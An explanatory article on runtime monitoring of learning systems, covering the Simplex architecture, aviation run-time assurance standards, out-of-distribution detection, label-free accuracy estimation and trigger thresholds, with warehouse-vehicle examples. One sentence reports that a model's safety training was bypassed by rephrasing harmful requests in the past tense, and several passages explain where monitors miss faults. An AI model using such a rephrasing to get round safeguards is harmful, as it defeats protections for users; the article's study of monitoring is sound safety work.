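# Runtime monitoring of decision quality in learning systems

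## What does it mean to monitor decisions while a system runs?

Runtime monitoring means checking a system against stated criteria while it operates and intervening when a check fails. A boiler's overheat cut-out does this with one sensor and one temperature limit. Monitoring is much harder for a learning system, whose decisions come from a model fitted to data, because no engineer can work out what the model will do next by reading it line by line.

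Imagine a vehicle that carries goods around a warehouse. A learned policy, a function fitted to data that turns sensor readings into an action, chooses its speed. A planner searches for a path from the loading dock to the right shelf, and a scoring rule ranks the candidate paths on clearance (how far they stay from obstacles), progress towards the shelf, and smoothness. The vehicle makes several such choices a second and nobody checks each one, so its designers have to set criteria in advance for an acceptable choice. They also need a monitor, a component that checks the running system against those criteria and can raise an alarm or intervene.

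The speed policy may be a frozen model, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed during operation, or it may undergo continual learning, in which data from the vehicle's own trips keep changing the parameters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Designers can check a learned AI for safety before release and repeat the checks for each new version. They cannot qualify each version of a learning AI, so the checks have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA still regards that as a research topic. Even a frozen model's decisions can get worse when the warehouse changes. New shelving or a freshly polished floor, for example, can take the vehicle outside the conditions its designers planned for. Engineers call such change over time drift.

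### Why testing before release is not enough

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Department of Defense, argues that advanced autonomous machines can't be tested exhaustively and then left alone, because their state spaces are too large. A machine's state space is the set of all distinct situations it could be in, counting every combination of inputs, memory contents, mission and possible actions. Ordinary testing can cover the very small state space of an anti-lock brake, which compares an easily understood reading with a threshold. But every further input multiplies the combinations. Ten readings with ten levels each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second. An eleventh reading raises that to more than 3,000 years.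 This growth is called the state-space explosion.

Sparrow and colleagues also doubt that testing a sample of situations works. Testers can draw conclusions about the whole from a sample only if they know how often each situation comes up in use, and for autonomous machines they probably do not. Small changes in input can also produce large changes in response, so a pass in one situation is weak evidence of a pass in similar ones. Machines that learn after release are harder still to test, because testers struggle even to predict which states the machines might later reach.

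Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating how many hours of testing a system would need. If a machine has run for *n* hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Commercial aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, so testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Aircraft get certified because engineers also examine how the design works. With that prior confidence, *n* hours without failure support a forecast of roughly 10*n* more, but a neural network has no comparable design to examine.

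These are arguments about limits, not measurements of any particular machine, and they matter more the rarer failures must be. A warehouse owner who can accept a scraped shelf every thousand hours will learn a good deal from testing. Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the tests must follow the true pattern of use, which Sparrow and colleagues think testers lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the worry to current general-purpose models, whose range of possible uses is too wide for designers to anticipate every failure. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

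That leaves checking the situations that actually arise, when they arise.

### The architecture in the aviation standard

The usual design for monitoring decisions at runtime is based on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha published in 2001. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, describes how an unverified high-performance component runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified component when the machine nears the edge of its safe region. Engineers have since used this design in flight control and spacecraft. ASTM International (2021) sets it out for unmanned aircraft in standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The same architecture can be used in the warehouse with little change.

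| Component | What it does | In the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the normal output | The learned speed policy |
| Input manager | Screens incoming data before the safety components use them | Compares wheel speed with position readings |
| Safety monitor | Compares outputs or behaviour with limits and selects the source of control | Compares the chosen speed with the limit for that aisle |
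| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source | Connects the policy or the fallback to the motor |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Supplies a known output that keeps the machine safe | Slows to a crawl, or brakes to a standstill |

"Complex" is slightly misleading, because it covers any component that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks, whether because it contains a neural network or because it came off the shelf without the paperwork. In one of the standard's worked examples, the complex function is a human pilot. The US Air Force's F-16s carry an automatic system that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies it clear and hands control back. The other four components do need assurance, meaning enough evidence that their builders worked with acceptable rigour. The level required depends on how dangerous a failure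 would be.

The input manager runs two sorts of check. A range check catches impossible values. For example, a compass heading stored as a 32-bit number can go far beyond 360 degrees, but only values from 0 to 360 are valid. A consistency check uses a known model of how the machine behaves to compare independent measurements. If the warehouse vehicle's wheels report two metres per second while its position stays the same, either the wheels are slipping or a sensor is wrong. The fallback may use only data that pass these checks, so a bad sensor that causes the policy to fail should not also affect the fallback when it has to take over.

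Designers then draw two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the monitor acts while there is still time to respond. Most of the time the vehicle stays inside both. If it crosses the threshold, the fallback takes over. The fallback may bring the vehicle back inside, after which the monitor can return control to the policy, or it may hold the vehicle between the two boundaries, for example by waiting in front of a blocked aisle. Designers also have to prevent "chattering", in which control flips rapidly between policy and fallback.

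None of this protects the vehicle everywhere. ASTM defines coverage with a short formula. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of operating conditions in which each fallback demonstrably works, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor demonstrably detects misbehaviour. Then

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

The vehicle is protected only where at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can handle it. Suppose the emergency brake works only on dry concrete and the obstacle sensor works only in good light. Then neither a well-lit wet floor nor a dark dry one is covered. The standard requires designers to compute the covered region and to rely on the monitors and fallbacks only within it.

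### What a monitor can watch

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation of work at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, lists four things a monitor can watch. The first is the model's inputs, for instance to flag lighting in which the policy is known to do badly. The second is the model's internal state, where some activation patterns in a neural network accompany low confidence or poor performance. The third is the outputs, which may violate a stated bound or contradict one another. The fourth is the state of the whole system, such as whether the vehicle is still in its lane.

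Inputs, outputs and the behaviour of the larger machine reveal problems at different times and establish different things. An unfamiliar input gives early warning, but the policy may handle it well. A vehicle out of its lane is clearly in trouble, but by then it may have little room to stop. Under F3269-21, the safety monitor should watch outputs, the behaviour of the larger machine, or both, while the input manager screens inputs. None of these checks requires understanding the inside of the model, which is a large part of their appeal. In safety-argument templates written for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the work among guards for the environment, for health and for behaviour.

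Cofer's team tried several of these at once on an aircraft moving along the ground. A neural network guided the steering by estimating the position of the runway centreline from camera images. Separate monitors used satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors to calculate how far the aircraft had strayed, and the system relied on whichever had the smallest error. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. The system could let the aircraft proceed normally, slow it or halt it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team then planted a fault by training the network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the arrangement can catch a fault its builders anticipated,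 but Cofer gives no failure rates, so it does not show how often other faults would be missed.

### A simple guard, or evidence about the model?

Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the model. If they cannot, the architecture only moves the verification problem from the model to the monitor and fallback.

Bloomfield and Rushby build their report around this difficulty. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the model as little as possible and base the safety argument on guards, which are monitors that check the model's behaviour from outside. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much their safety case relies on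 the model itself behaving well.

The guard is at its best in a case like the geofence. An unmanned aircraft is safe, let us say, as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation can tell whether it has, and conventional guidance can turn it round if it strays. Nothing in that argument depends on why the model steers as it does. It follows, or seems to, that engineers can retrain or replace the model without redoing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promise "separation" and explains its attraction: learned components change too quickly for anyone to certify the full system afresh each time. The same paper warns that the promise holds only under conditions that nobody had stated precisely, and that a widely used certification pattern violates them. (Changing the criteria after approval,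 as opposed to the model, raises separate questions.)

The case for evidence about the model starts with perception. A guard meant to stop a car from hitting pedestrians needs their locations, which usually come from another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across an Arizona road in March 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a flawless braking rule that relied on those classifications would have been using inaccurate information about the road.

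A guard can avoid learned perception by using something cruder, such as automatic emergency braking. But forward collisions are not the only hazard, and abrupt braking is a poor response to many of the others. If the guard triggers too easily, the main software may also have to avoid safe and efficient manoeuvres that would set off the brakes. Better perception would detect hazards earlier and allow a gentler response. Two imperfect systems that each fail once in ten thousand demands would fail together only once in a hundred million if their failures were independent, but there is no practical way to establish that independence, and some scenes are hard for every system.

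Bloomfield and Rushby nonetheless favor guards, and more firmly over time. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues also want to move from evaluating models to assuring whole systems, with a Simplex arrangement at run time, but their paper is a research agenda and reports no test. However, Bloomfield and Rushby concede in the 2025 paper that where AI supplies most of a system's function, checking it will probably take more AI. Someone then has to produce evidence about the checker.

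In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha (2026), identify the limited performance of simple monitors as a major bottleneck. Such architectures normally forbid the monitor from using a learned model's outputs, but the paper derives conditions under which it may do so without losing the formal safety guarantee.

If people never enter the warehouse vehicle's aisles, a conventional positioning system and a brake can enforce a geofence, and most of the safety argument can rest on that guard. If people and vehicles share the aisles, the designers need evidence about whatever detects the people. They may be able to avoid needing that evidence by keeping people and vehicles apart. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a shuttle bus that no longer needs sophisticated perception once its operators give it a track of its own.

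### Three kinds of acceptance criteria

Whatever mix the designers choose, the monitor needs a definite criterion to compare decisions with. The warehouse vehicle makes three different kinds of decision, and each needs its own kind of criterion.

The monitor checks the vehicle's speed against an acceptable output range. The designers might allow up to 2 metres per second in an empty aisle, but no more than 0.5 within three metres of a person. The range depends on the situation, but the check only compares numbers, regardless of how the policy arrived at the speed. If the policy outputs 1.4 metres per second beside a person, the monitor rejects that output and the fallback slows the vehicle.

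The planner needs an iteration limit, which is the maximum number of steps it may take before it must stop. In a cluttered warehouse, a search can take a very long time, and a vehicle that is still searching is either blocking the way or following an old path. The designers might allow 5,000 steps, after which the planner must return the best complete path it has found or report that it has none. Unlike the speed range, the iteration limit does not directly test whether the path is good.

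The designers judge the path with a merit function, which combines several measures into one number. Suppose clearance, progress and smoothness each get a value between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A roomy detour with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.76. A direct route that passes close to the shelving, with values of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.9, scores 0.68, so the planner takes the detour. The monitor also needs a minimum score below which the vehicle stays put, because even the highest-ranked path may be a poor one. And because a high value for progress can make up for a low one for clearance, the designers may add a hard constraint, which a path must meet whatever its score, such as never coming within 30 centimetres of an obstacle.

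These checks measure how good a decision was given what was known when the vehicle made it, not how the trip turned out. The vehicle may pass them all, choosing a permitted speed and a high-scoring path well within the step limit, and still hit a pallet that falls into the aisle a moment later. It may also make a bad decision, such as driving past a worker at full speed, and hit nobody.

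## What can be measured before the outcome is known?

If an autonomous vehicle hits a fallen pallet, the collision is weak evidence that the vehicle made a bad decision. Judging the decision requires comparing the likely results of each option, given what the vehicle's sensors had detected when it chose.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a learning system in Microsoft's cloud service that decides how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. Suppose four in five machines with a certain fault history recover within two minutes, and a reboot takes ten. Rebooting at once always means ten minutes of downtime. Waiting two minutes first means at most two minutes of downtime when the machine recovers and twelve when it doesn't, so the average is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 minutes. Waiting is the better decision,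 even though one time in five it causes a longer outage than an immediate reboot would have. If engineers treated every twelve-minute outage as a mistake, they would end up rebooting these machines at once, which causes at least two and a half times as much downtime on average.

Luck averages out over many decisions, so a long enough record of outcomes reveals decision quality. But the record often arrives too late to help, or is missing outcomes that will never be known.

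### Late and missing outcomes

A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains. A subscriber counts as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a borrower may default months after the lender approved the loan, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

Uneven delays also distort the record. On a news site, clicks on a sensational headline arrive quickly, so a system that learns from the clicks received so far will favour such headlines for a while. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this with data from Microsoft's MSN news site by moving the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest. The resulting policy looked 1.3 times as good in training as it was on later data. Their remedy was to wait the same time after every decision and record a reward of zero if no click had arrived by then. The wait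 was ten minutes for MSN, but it would be months for a lender.

Some outcomes never become known, because the system can record only the result of the option it chose. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The cloud service had the data it needed by chance. Its old rule was to wait ten minutes every time, so its logs showed when each machine had recovered, and engineers could work out how much time any shorter wait would have wasted. They estimated that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19 per cent. Once the learned policy starts rebooting machines after one minute, engineers can no longer tell which machines would have recovered during the next minute.

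A decision can also change the outcome that engineers would use to check it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, mentions medical models whose predictions influence treatment. If a model flags a patient as high-risk and doctors then treat the patient successfully, the recovery makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

### Why one score cannot locate a fault

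Even after a bad outcome, engineers need to know what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision-making into perception (establishing what is there), reasoning (working out what it means and what will happen next) and selection (choosing a course of action). If the warehouse vehicle passes 20 centimetres from a worker, its camera software may have missed the worker, its planner may have wrongly predicted that the worker would step back, or its scoring rule may have ranked a tight path first even though detection and prediction were both right. The clearance is the same in each case, but the first fault calls for better training images, the second for a better model of how people move, and the third for a heavier weight on clearance.

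The Uber crash described earlier shows that a single outcome can fit several explanations. Before investigators had finished their work, Sparrow and colleagues listed some that fitted the early news reports, offering them only as illustrations. The software might have misclassified the woman as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was on the road. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger but left the response to the human driver, because so many such detections were false alarms. Investigators later needed the car's internal records to establish that the software had kept changing its classification of her and had wrongly predicted her path. These findings implicate perception and reasoning.

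Engineers can separate the stages only by recording what passes between them. They compare the machine's world model, its stored description of its surroundings, with what was there. If the description was wrong, they look at perception. If it was right but the forecast was wrong, they look at reasoning. If the machine had an accurate picture but chose against the mission's priorities, the fault is in selection. This is hard because the world model may not resemble anything a person would write down, and it can be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle's model may place every obstacle correctly but omit how slippery the floor is. Sparrow and colleagues also concede that some AI systems have no clean divisions between the stages.

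Some bad scores also have causes that engineers can't fix. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. It should find fast-moving targets easily, so if it misses them, something is broken. With slow targets, raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms from wind-blown objects but makes the radar miss more real targets. The radar may be unable to distinguish a stationary target from its background, whatever the designers do.

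### Confidence and distance from the training data

Until the outcome is known, a monitor has to use proxy measures, quantities available now that stand in for it. The most convenient is the model's own confidence. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a useful confidence figure should track the size of the error or give the probability that a classification is correct. Engineers call a model calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. They can check this on examples with known answers, but the check assumes that future inputs will resemble those examples.

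*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar. A classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs divides its confidence between "cat" and "dog". It may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence because the picture happens to contain some feature that separates dogs from cats. Conversely, low confidence may mean only that an ordinary picture is ambiguous, so a monitor that treats it as a sign of unfamiliar input will raise false alarms.

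Distance from the training data is a more direct test of unfamiliarity. The monitor takes the features that a neural network computes just before its final answer, written as a list of numbers *z*, and measures how far they lie from the centre *μ* of the nearest class in the training data. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

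where Σ describes how widely the training examples spread in each direction. A given distance therefore counts for less along a direction in which the training examples already vary a lot.

This assumes that unfamiliar things produce unusual features, but nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen dog as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen picture of a known class only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In larger networks, keeping only the features that best distinguished one set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones improved detection by more than ten percentage points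 on average. But features chosen for one set could make detection worse on others, and designers do not know in advance which unfamiliar things a system will encounter.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole premise of these detectors is flawed, which seems too strong as a claim about every use of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) cites a proof that perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but it also constructs detectors for cases where at least a fixed distance separates the two. That separation may well exist when a warehouse camera's lens cracks, but probably not when a new model of forklift looks much like the old one.

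A familiar input doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of developers who tuned a model for the highest overall score and ended up with one that had never learned a particular traffic sign. The sign lies well inside the conditions the model should handle, so a distance check is unlikely to flag it.

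### Agreement with a second method

A monitor can compare a model's answer with one from another source rather than rely on the model's confidence. Cofer's team built runway monitors that did this using satellite positioning and inertial sensors. The review by Naveed and colleagues also describes using an auxiliary model, a second model trained for the same task, whose disagreements with the first suggest possible errors.

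Most methods for estimating a model's accuracy without known answers use only that model's own outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that these methods become less reliable as conditions change, because the change also biases those outputs. The paper adds a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as a reference outside the model being tested.

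Agreement between the two methods is reassuring only to the extent that they fail in different ways. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, so two copies of one network may confidently make the same mistake. When the methods disagree, the reference may be the one that is wrong.

Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, proposes comparing a system's outputs with human expectations. Her example is a system that recommends treatments after training on data from several hospitals. A particular hospital may have its own protocol, and a recommendation that was accurate in training may break it. Fitting another model to similar data would not help, because the protocol is not in the data. Onnes also cautions against flagging outputs just because they are improbable, since even the right output becomes less probable as the number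 of possible outputs grows.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can estimate a model's current accuracy before new outcomes arrive if they have the outcomes of earlier decisions, which are called labels. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. Suppose a music service predicts which customers will cancel. In last year's data, half the customers were active and half inactive, and the model was right for 90 per cent of the active ones and 60 per cent of the inactive ones, or 75 per cent overall. This month only 20 per cent are active. The new estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, which suggests that accuracy has fallen to 66 per cent.

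The calculation assumes that this month's inactive customers behave like last year's. Statisticians call this assumption covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but each input leads to the same outcomes as before. Under the alternative assumption, label shift, the proportions of the outcomes change but customers who cancel look the same as before. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same old labelled data and new unlabelled data can be consistent with both assumptions, even though the two imply different error rates. More unlabelled data will not show which assumption is right, so engineers need some other reason to choose between them.

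Leest and colleagues tested how much error the wrong assumption can cause, using real data from a music subscription service. In one scenario they raised the share of less active customers. In another they simulated a software fault in which a failed join between two database tables recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers. Both changes make customers look less active, but the second doesn't change their real behaviour. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model identifies more of the customers who leave and wrongly flags fewer of those who stay. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

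| What really changed | Assume the score has not changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and assigns it the old record's outcome, assuming that only the way data is recorded has changed. Each method did well when its assumption held. When both changes happened together, as they can in practice, the methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

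Leest and colleagues propose replaying known software faults on old labelled data, then reweighting the result to match current customers. When they made data go missing in the subscription case, the method's average F1 error was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting alone. The method gave the best estimate in most of their tests, but the faults were simulated, and the main tests assumed that engineers already knew about all of them. In a twelve-week illustration with some faults added, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a team relying on the estimate would not have learned of the drop for more than five weeks.

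The size of a shift is a poor proxy for harm. In week six of the same illustration, the join failed for a substantial share of customers, yet repairing it would have helped little. A changed mapping of payment methods was doing more damage. Many teams watch for drift in the inputs because they have no labels, but Leest and colleagues point out that such drift correlates only weakly with real loss of performance.

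### How would another policy have done?

Inverse propensity scoring uses logged outcomes to estimate whether a different policy would do better than the one in use, before the new policy makes any live decisions. It requires that the system chose its actions partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice.

For each logged decision, let *x* be the situation, *a* the action taken, *r* the reward and *p* the probability with which the system chose that action. Let π be the candidate policy, so that π(*x*) is the action it would have chosen. With *N* logged decisions, the estimate of its average reward is

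IPS(π) = (1/N) × the sum of r/p over the decisions where π(x) = a.

Decisions on which the candidate would have acted differently contribute zero. Suppose the candidate's action in one situation would earn reward *r*, and the logging system picks that action with probability *p*. The decision contributes *r*/*p* if the system picks that action and zero otherwise. Dividing by *p* compensates for the times the system picks another action, so the average contribution is *p* × (*r*/*p*) = *r*, the reward the candidate would have earned.

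Suppose there are four logged decisions, and the candidate would have made the same choice in two of them. Those two earned rewards of 1 and 0, and the system had chosen them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. The estimate is (1/0.5 + 0/0.8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2/4 = 0.5. A plain average of the two matching rewards is also 0.5, but only by coincidence. If the successful action had been the one with probability 0.8, the estimate would have been 1.25/4, or about 0.31, because likelier actions appear in the log more often and so each appearance must count for less.

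Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If the system had chosen the successful action with probability 0.05, that one success would count as 20, and the estimate would be 5, although the maximum possible value is 1. For an action that is chosen with probability *p* and always earns 1, the variance of a single contribution is 1/*p* − 1, which is 1 when *p* is 0.5, 19 when it is 0.05, and 99 when it is 0.01. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on rare, very large contributions. If the system never tries an action, the log contains no information about it.

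Agarwal and colleagues give an error bound proportional to 1/√(ε*N*), where ε is the smallest probability given to any action and *N* is the amount of logged data. Halving ε therefore reduces precision as much as discarding half the data. However, the same log can be used to evaluate many policies. They estimate that a team could evaluate a billion policies with the data needed for 21 A/B tests, in which each policy runs live on its own share of users.

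Random choice is harmless when the worst result is a dull headline. The warehouse vehicle can't try out speeds at random beside a worker, so its designers could use the method only to compare options that are already acceptable. The estimate is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether any particular one was good.

### Microsoft's Decision Service

The Decision Service, which Agarwal and colleagues built around this method, was choosing the top news stories for all logged-in users of MSN's home page by early 2016. It picked a story at random for a third of requests. With 30 stories to choose from, each had about a 1.1 per cent chance of being picked this way, so a click on a story that only the random draw would pick was given a weight of roughly 90. MSN could tolerate such large weights because it received thousands of requests a second. The smaller site Complex, with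 about 35,000 events a day, was much more sensitive to statistical noise.

In a two-week experiment, the click rate on one section of the page was more than 25 per cent higher than with the editors' ordering. Another section, with ten times the traffic, gained 5.3 per cent. Clicks are a proxy for whether readers value the site, and a policy could raise them by promoting poor content. Here, visits per user and visit length held steady or improved.

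The service could also compare policies as the data came in. Agarwal and colleagues replayed a day of MSN traffic and compared the learned policy with three simple rules: always showing the first, second or third story in the editors' ranking. New estimates appeared, on average, within ten seconds of each completed interaction. The learned policy overtook the editors' first choice after 65,000 interactions, about a minute's traffic at a thousand requests a second, and finished the day 42 per cent ahead. A policy trained on one day and then frozen achieved 73 per cent of the click rate of a freshly trained policy on the second day and 46 per cent on the third.

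Agarwal and colleagues raised the possibility of using these comparisons to trigger a rollback, in which the system restores the previous policy if the new one falls too far behind the estimate for the old one. Several customers planned to install alerts based on the estimates, but none had yet put them into production.

Any such alert would depend on accurate logs. With correct data, estimates made in training came within 5 per cent of those on later test data. When the team changed a tenth of the recorded actions, the two estimates differed by a factor of three. The same kind of error occurs when an editor overrides the system but the log keeps the original probability. When the training data included a clue to the chosen action, the estimates differed by a factor of 8.7.

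### Stop, slow or continue

There isn't time for a monitor on a moving aircraft to collect thousands of outcomes. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) examines an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway, a task much like the one Cofer's team studied. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steered by those estimates. Professional pilots helped set the requirement that the aircraft stay within two metres of the centreline.

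The aircraft's true position is unknown during taxiing, so the monitor calculated an assurance measure, the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the line. It used a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model that updates its probabilities with each new reading. The model combined several proxies: the neural network's two estimates, a separate reading of the image, and a check for images unlike the training data. It gave less weight to images that the check flagged. It also forecast the assurance measure about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to run off the side after crossing the two-metre limit.

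If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30 per cent, the monitor treated the requirement as broken. The system then translated the measure into a command to stop, slow down or continue, using a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway. The 30 per cent figure came from engineers' judgement about how to balance the risk of an overrun against the cost of stopping too often. (A monitor that repeats such a test many times a minute will also cross its threshold by chance now and then.)

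Asaadi and colleagues tested the measure in a flight simulator, which supplied the aircraft's true position. One version of the neural network was trained only on clear-weather images. Under an overcast midday sky, its estimates caught 1 per cent of the moments when the aircraft was more than two metres off the line. The assurance measure caught 99 per cent of them, but also raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the moments when the aircraft's position was acceptable. In clear weather shortly before noon, the network's estimates caught 20 per cent of these deviations. The assurance measure caught 80 per cent, with false alarms in 2 per cent of the acceptable moments.

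These large improvements came from a model simple enough for engineers to inspect. But the team fitted that model to about 37,000 simulated images with known positions, and they acknowledge that the model itself needs assurance. The paper reports how well the measure detected a breach, but not how often the stop and slow commands kept the aircraft on the runway.

### What the monitoring literature covers

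Naveed and colleagues reviewed 100 academic works and 36 from company websites, white papers and similar sources, excluding large language models. Nearly half of these works described monitoring that needs no true outcomes, which was more common in the academic works (52 per cent) than in the others (36 per cent). Drift in the data and the model's performance received the most attention.

Only about 13 per cent of the works included an evaluation in industry. More than half relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or other academic tests, and almost a quarter proposed a solution without formally evaluating it. Only one work monitored business results such as customer retention or return on investment. Naveed and colleagues suggest that authors may consider such results too straightforward to write about. Even so, a company choosing a drift detector will find plenty of published advice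 on how to detect changes in its data, but very little evidence of how often such changes lead to lost customers.

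## How is a range of acceptable outputs set?

Most of the work is choosing the limits, since checking whether a number lies within them is easy. Designers can set a minimum and a maximum, limit how fast an output changes, make the limit depend on the situation, or restrict combinations of outputs.

| Kind of range | Rule for the warehouse vehicle | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
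| Fixed minimum and maximum | Speed between 0 and 2 m/s | A corrupted command of 40 m/s | 1.8 m/s towards a worker |
| Limit on rate of change | Speed rises by at most 0.5 m/s each second | A sudden jump from 0.3 to 1.9 m/s | A command that creeps up slowly, or one that has frozen |
| Limit that depends on the situation | At most 0.5 m/s within three metres of a person | 1.4 m/s beside a worker | 1.4 m/s beside a worker the camera has not detected |
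| Limit on how outputs relate | Speed squared divided by turning radius stays below 1 m/s² | 1.5 m/s in a turn of one-metre radius, which could tip the load | A smooth drive to the wrong shelf |

The rate limit covers only increases, because a limit on every change would also block an emergency stop. NASA used a similar limiter on an F-15 whose neural network learned in flight.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, wrote checks of all these kinds for a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft by camera. Fixed limits apply to the network's estimates of position and heading, and to the brightness of the image. A rate check flags estimates that jump around, and another check flags estimates that stay exactly the same for too long. Another rule uses position and heading together to flag an aircraft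 that is near the right edge of the runway and keeps pointing further right for more than, say, ten seconds. The monitor can also switch between two networks. One performs better overall, but the other is less sensitive to dirt on the lens, so the monitor uses it when dirt covers certain parts of the image.

An output can pass all such checks and still be wrong. For example, the network may estimate that the aircraft is one metre left of the centreline when it is three metres to the right. That estimate is within the limits, and it may also change smoothly and fit the estimated heading. In the runway simulations by Asaadi and colleagues, a two-metre range check on the clear-weather network's estimates would have missed almost every real deviation under an overcast sky. Detecting such errors requires an independent measurement, such as a satellite position.

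### The bound and the trigger threshold

The ASTM standard *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* uses two boundaries, a predefined bound that the machine must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it where the fallback takes over. Designers derive the threshold from the bound and must leave enough time between the two for the monitor to notice the problem, select and start a fallback, and switch to it, and for the fallback to take effect. The standard requires designers to quantify these delays.

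Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, show why the bound alone is not enough. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but it can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. The threshold has to keep the machine inside the safe set.

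Suppose the warehouse vehicle must stop at least 0.5 metres from any obstacle. That is the bound. Suppose also that 0.3 seconds pass between the vehicle reaching the threshold and the brakes taking hold, and that the brakes then slow it by 2 m/s². A vehicle moving at speed *v* covers 0.3*v* during the delay and *v*²/(2 × 2) while braking, so the monitor must act at a distance of

D(v) = 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/4.

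| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.06 m | 0.71 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 1.05 m |
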